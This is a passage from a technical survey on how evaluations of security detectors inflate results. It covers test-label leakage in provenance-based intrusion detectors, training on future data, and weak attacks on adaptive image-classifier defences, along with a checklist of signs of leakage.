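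The attack software can leave a trace of its own. When the 30% hider used the same positions in every image, the retrained detector's error fell from 22.8% to 14.6%, although it was not given the positions. The original detector did not improve. Reusing the embedding key had a similar effect in the steganalysis study described earlier. An evaluator should therefore randomise whatever a real attacker would randomise before splitting the output into training and test sets.

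An analyst with a second detector of a different design could have switched to it without waiting for the network to be retrained. A detector based on hand-designed image statistics, which the hider had not targeted, had a total error of 35.3% on the attacked images before any retraining. Retraining it on the attack lowered this only to 34.2%. So the second detector was the better choice until the network was retrained, and the network was better after that, at least until the hider adapted again.

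### How long the repair takes and how long it lasts

A retrained score matters to an operator who can update the detector faster than attackers can change their methods. Suppose the detector catches a share *d*₀ of a new attack before the update and *d*₁ after it. If the update takes *a* days and the attacker needs another *b* days to find a reply, the average detection rate over the cycle is

(*a* *d*₀ + *b* *d*₁)/(*a* + *b*),

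provided that attacks arrive at a steady rate. With the detection rates from the steganography experiment and an invented flow of 100 attacks a day, a 30-day cycle gives:

| Days until the update | Days until the attacker's reply | Average detection | Attacks missed before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 73% | 100 |
| 7 | 23 | 58% | 697 |
| 15 | 15 | 38% | 1,494 |
| 29 | 1 | 3% | 2,888 |

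The 75.8% average is a fair summary of the first row but a very poor one of the last. An average is also the wrong measure when one successful attack does lasting damage. A mail provider can tolerate a bad day of spam, but updating an intrusion detector after a theft does not recover the stolen files.

The delay includes the time needed to notice the attack and collect examples. A detector that misses 99.6% of an attack flags hardly any examples itself, so they have to come from complaints, investigations or other detectors. Tang and colleagues' analyst avoided this problem because she knew the hider's method and could make 150,000 examples herself. Most operators would have to retrain on far fewer, but that can still help a great deal. In the study of fake faces, five videos of a new kind of fake nearly halved the worst error.

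Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can influence the training data of a classifier that its operator retrains online on live traffic. Neither of the two detection rates in step 6 measures attacks on this update process, in which someone sends inputs to corrupt the next version.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies a learner who watches a real attacker and adapts, while the attacker knows the current predictor and which changes are permitted. It also gives an algorithm for a related model in which the learner can consult an imperfect attacker. The algorithm guarantees a small error if the attacker is "stationary" and doesn't learn or adapt over time. The retrained score also depends on the attacker being stationary.

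### Four systems that chose by test labels

Accidental leaks are harder to interpret, because the builder reports the result as an ordinary test. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, looked for them in provenance-based intrusion detectors. These detectors read a graph of what a computer's processes, files and network connections did to one another, and flag the suspicious parts. Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine systems and found four that used the labels of the test attacks to make a choice:

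| System | What the code chose | How it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | Training epoch | Best overall accuracy measure on the test data |
| Velox | Training epoch | Best ranking score on the test data |
| ThreaTrace | When to stop retraining a series of models | Test recall above 80% and test precision above 70% |
| MAGIC | Threshold | A target detection rate on the test data |

Four others (Flash, NodLink, CAPTAIN and ProvCTDG) had selection rules that did not use the attack labels. The ninth, Kairos, used fixed cut-offs whose origin nobody had documented, and Moon and colleagues do not assume a leak. They also found that PIDSMaker, a framework that makes results easier to compare by running many such detectors under common conditions, chose the epoch by test score for every system in it.

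To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and Velox on two computers' records from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each copy went through the training data 12 times, and they evaluated it at seven points during training. They scored the copies from 0 to 1 by attack detection precision (ADP), the share of attack campaigns that produce at least one correct alarm, averaged over different levels of precision.

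| Detector and computer | Epoch with the best test score | Last epoch | Epoch with the lowest loss on harmless validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.277 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

Nobody retrained the detectors between the columns. Picking one of seven versions by its test score nearly doubled the reported performance, except for Orthrus on THEIA, where it slightly more than doubled it. This selection did not change which of the two detectors scored higher on each computer.

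Most of the gain came from picking the epoch at which each copy happened to score best on this particular test, rather than from an earlier epoch being better in general. Moon and colleagues tested this by choosing each copy's epoch according to the average test score of the other 39. This would have found a generally better epoch if there were one, but the resulting scores were within 0.04 of those for the last epoch.

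These four cases are worse than usual. Across 30 combinations of detector, settings and computer, the last epoch scored lower than the test-selected one in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032. Many of the detectors scored close to zero under either rule, so their scores could not fall much. The experiment also doesn't show how much MAGIC's threshold rule affected its scores, because Moon and colleagues left that threshold unchanged. Even the clean scores may involve some leakage, because the detectors' other settings came from PIDSMaker and nobody has established how its developers chose them.

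#### Labels that enter through the scoring

Test labels can inflate a result even after the detector has finished running. Flash and ThreaTrace use a scoring rule that counts a missed attack item as detected if a correct alarm lies within two links of it in the graph. The rule also discards any false alarm within two links of an attack item. On CADETS, ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, and its precision under this rule was 93.8%. Only seven of those alarms were on items in ThreaTrace's own list of attack items, so its precision without the rule was 0.7%.

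An alarm next to an attack may well help an investigator. But an operator planning staff time would mistake 93.8% for the share of alarms that are correct.

### Calibrating on the test period

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested detectors of the same type under stricter rules. They object that choosing an epoch or threshold on the test period gives the detector information that no operator would have before deployment. In their main tests, they chose the epoch using attacks from an earlier period and set the threshold to the highest score of any harmless item in the validation data.

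Guerra and colleagues show how much choosing a threshold on the test period could raise a detector's F1. Their detector, Theseus, had an F1 of 0.251 on THEIA at the validation threshold. When they lowered the threshold to 60% of its validation value, F1 rose to 0.623 and the false-positive rate rose from about 0.01% to 0.03%. They present 0.623 as a sensitivity test and keep 0.251 in their main table, though a less careful report could have given the higher figure as its result. As a declared ceiling, 0.623 is still useful because it shows that Theseus's scores separate attacks from harmless activity much better than the F1 at the validation threshold suggests.

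They also compared the learned detectors with a list of the program names and paths seen in training. The list flags any process whose name or path is new. At the chosen thresholds, it had a higher F1 than every learned detector on all four computers, although its F1 was below 0.03 on two of them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the learned detectors, because the list flagged more harmless processes than most of them did. With the lowered threshold, Theseus beat the list on THEIA and raised fewer false alarms. But anyone who claims that a detector has learned how attackers behave should at least show that it beats such a list.

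### Training on the future

Information from the future can also leak into training. Suppose a malware family first appears in June, and an evaluator has 100 samples of it in a collection that covers the whole year. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in training and the rest in the test set, so the test measures performance on a known attack. An operator who installed the detector in May would have had no samples of the family, so for that operator it was a held-out attack.

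Security researchers have long complained about this. Moon and colleagues cite *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022), which treats data leakage, biased samples and unsuitable measures as threats to a study's validity. They also cite *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), which showed why tests of malware classifiers need to respect chronological order.

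MAGIC's released procedure breaks that order in two ways. Its training data include events recorded after the test window, and its preprocessing removes from the training graph every link that touches an item labelled as part of an attack. Guerra and colleagues avoid the second step because a process that takes part in an attack may have run harmlessly for days beforehand, and a deployed detector would have had access to that history. Deleting it because of a later label makes the process look new during the test, which raises its suspicion score.

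A strict order of training, then validation, then test is sometimes impractical. Guerra and colleagues kept the final period for scoring but drew both training and validation data from across the earlier period, because a strict order would have left too few attacks for choosing an epoch or discarded useful data on harmless activity. This compromise seems reasonable because the test results don't depend on future data, though the validation results may be too good.

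The effect of a leak across time on a detector's score is difficult to measure. Moon and colleagues scored Orthrus on a chronological version of CADETS and got a mean ADP of 0.32, slightly above the 0.28 for the usual version. The chronological version also contains a different set of attack campaigns, so the higher score doesn't show that the order is harmless. A fair comparison would score the same attacks twice and change only the training dates.

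### Defences that adjust to each input

Some defences keep changing while in use. Orthrus, for example, takes its 20 highest scores from the test period, sorts them into two groups and flags the upper group. This uses no labels, so it isn't the leak described above, but it assumes that the period contains an attack. In a month without attacks, it would still flag an upper group, and every alarm would be false. Guerra and colleagues disabled this step for that reason.

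*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences for image classifiers that run an optimisation on every image they receive. Some "purify" the image, altering it to undo a possible attack before it reaches the classifier. Others adjust the classifier's parameters or internal signals. In principle, a detector could use either method.

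An attacker might attack the frozen classifier without the adjustment. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label once some property of the image passes 50. The property starts at 40, and the attacker may raise it to 60 at most. An attack on the frozen classifier succeeds at 51 and stops there. If the defence then lowers the property by 5, to 46, the image gets the right label. The evaluator records a successful defence, although an attacker who knew about the adjustment would have raised the property to 56 and succeeded.

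In general, if *P* is the adjustment and *L* the quantity the attacker wants to lower, the deployed system computes *L*(*P*(*x*)). Its gradient is

∇[*L*(*P*(*x*))] = *J*(*x*)ᵀ ∇*L*(*P*(*x*)),

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *P*. An attack on the frozen classifier follows ∇*L*(*x*) instead. It therefore measures the slope at the wrong point and ignores how the adjustment responds when the image changes.

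AID-purifier, one of the nine, shows the difference. It trains a detector of attacked images and then alters each incoming image so that the detector is less likely to flag it. The figures are robust accuracies, so higher is better for the defender.

| Images | Frozen classifier alone | With AID-purifier, attack computed on the frozen classifier | With AID-purifier, attack computed on the whole defence |
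|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On the first two datasets, attacking the frozen classifier makes the purifier appear to raise robust accuracy by seven to nine points, when it actually lowers it by about five. On SVHN the purifier does help, but by 19 points rather than the apparent 52. Croce and colleagues add that ordinary adversarial training gives a classifier over 40% robust accuracy on SVHN without any purifier.

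Robust accuracy was lower than the earlier figure for all nine defences, by 5 to 52 points, and four of them left the classifier weaker than it had been without the defence. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and it took 518 times as long as the plain classifier to process an image. The largest real gain was from 0% to 33.7%, and it took 176 times as much computation. Robust classifiers that don't adapt do considerably better than 33.7%.

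Standard software made some of the original tests even weaker. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the classifier. When a defence's builders ran it on a robust frozen classifier and passed the results to the full defence, most of the "attacked" images were clean. For the SODEF defence, this gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images that had failed to fool the frozen classifier, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

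Attacking the frozen classifier can be a useful test. One of the nine defences only makes the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, so almost any image that fools the frozen classifier also fools the defended one. Transferred attacks reduced the robust accuracy of both to 63.7%, lower than the 66.6% from a method that submitted 10,000 queries per image. Evaluators should therefore combine both kinds of attack. They should also report the frozen classifier's own robust accuracy, since a defence that scores below it makes the classifier less robust.

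Some adaptive defences process several inputs together. The released code for one of them compares each image with altered copies of other attacked images in the same batch, so the verdict on one image depends on the rest of the batch. The evaluator then has to specify in the threat model whether the attacker controls one input or the whole batch. If a detector also retains what it has learned between inputs, the evaluator should record each verdict before the detector learns from that input, and restore the original state before each separate attack. Otherwise, the evaluator's earlier attempts will have trained the detector used in the next one.

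### Signs of leakage

A reviewer can find many leaks without rerunning the experiment.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The code scores every saved epoch on the test data and keeps the best | The builder chose the epoch by test labels |
| The paper and the code describe different threshold rules | The published threshold may have come from the test data |
| Separately trained models have identical detection rates but very different precision | Someone set each threshold to reach a target on the test data |
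| The report gives only the best of several training runs | The score includes luck |
| Training data carry later dates than the test attacks | The detector learned from the future |
| The builder removed training records because of a test label | Attacks look newer than they were |
| Versions of one starting input appear in both training and test data | The detector may recognise the source |
| The attack on an adaptive defence used only the frozen model | The attack may have missed part of the defence |

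MAGIC shows the second and third signs. Its paper describes a threshold based on false positives, but the released code sets the threshold to reach a target detection rate on the test data. Even without the code, the results suggest this, because precision ranged from 69.9% to 94.4% across six versions of the detector on CADETS while the detection rate was always 99.8%.

Good data separation is also easy to describe, so a report that doesn't describe it is worth questioning. *Learning to Verify*, for example, states that it divides its training images into four non-overlapping parts (20%, 50%, 15% and 15%) and reserves the official test set for the final evaluation.

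A reviewer who has the code can run two stronger checks. The first is to replace the test labels with random ones and rerun everything from the start with the same random seeds. The score will collapse, but the alarms should be identical, because nothing that produces an alarm should have read those labels. The second is to delete the later half of the test period and rerun. If the alarms in the earlier half change, the detector was using inputs that had not yet arrived.

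Neither check can detect a choice that developers made by hand before releasing the code. NodLink passes the audit's test for its threshold, but its developers picked five other settings by looking at results on the DARPA data. Only a record of how they made those choices, or a score on data that did not exist at the time, can show whether that mattered. Where there is no record, Moon and colleagues mark independence from the test labels as "not established", which counts as neither a violation nor a pass.
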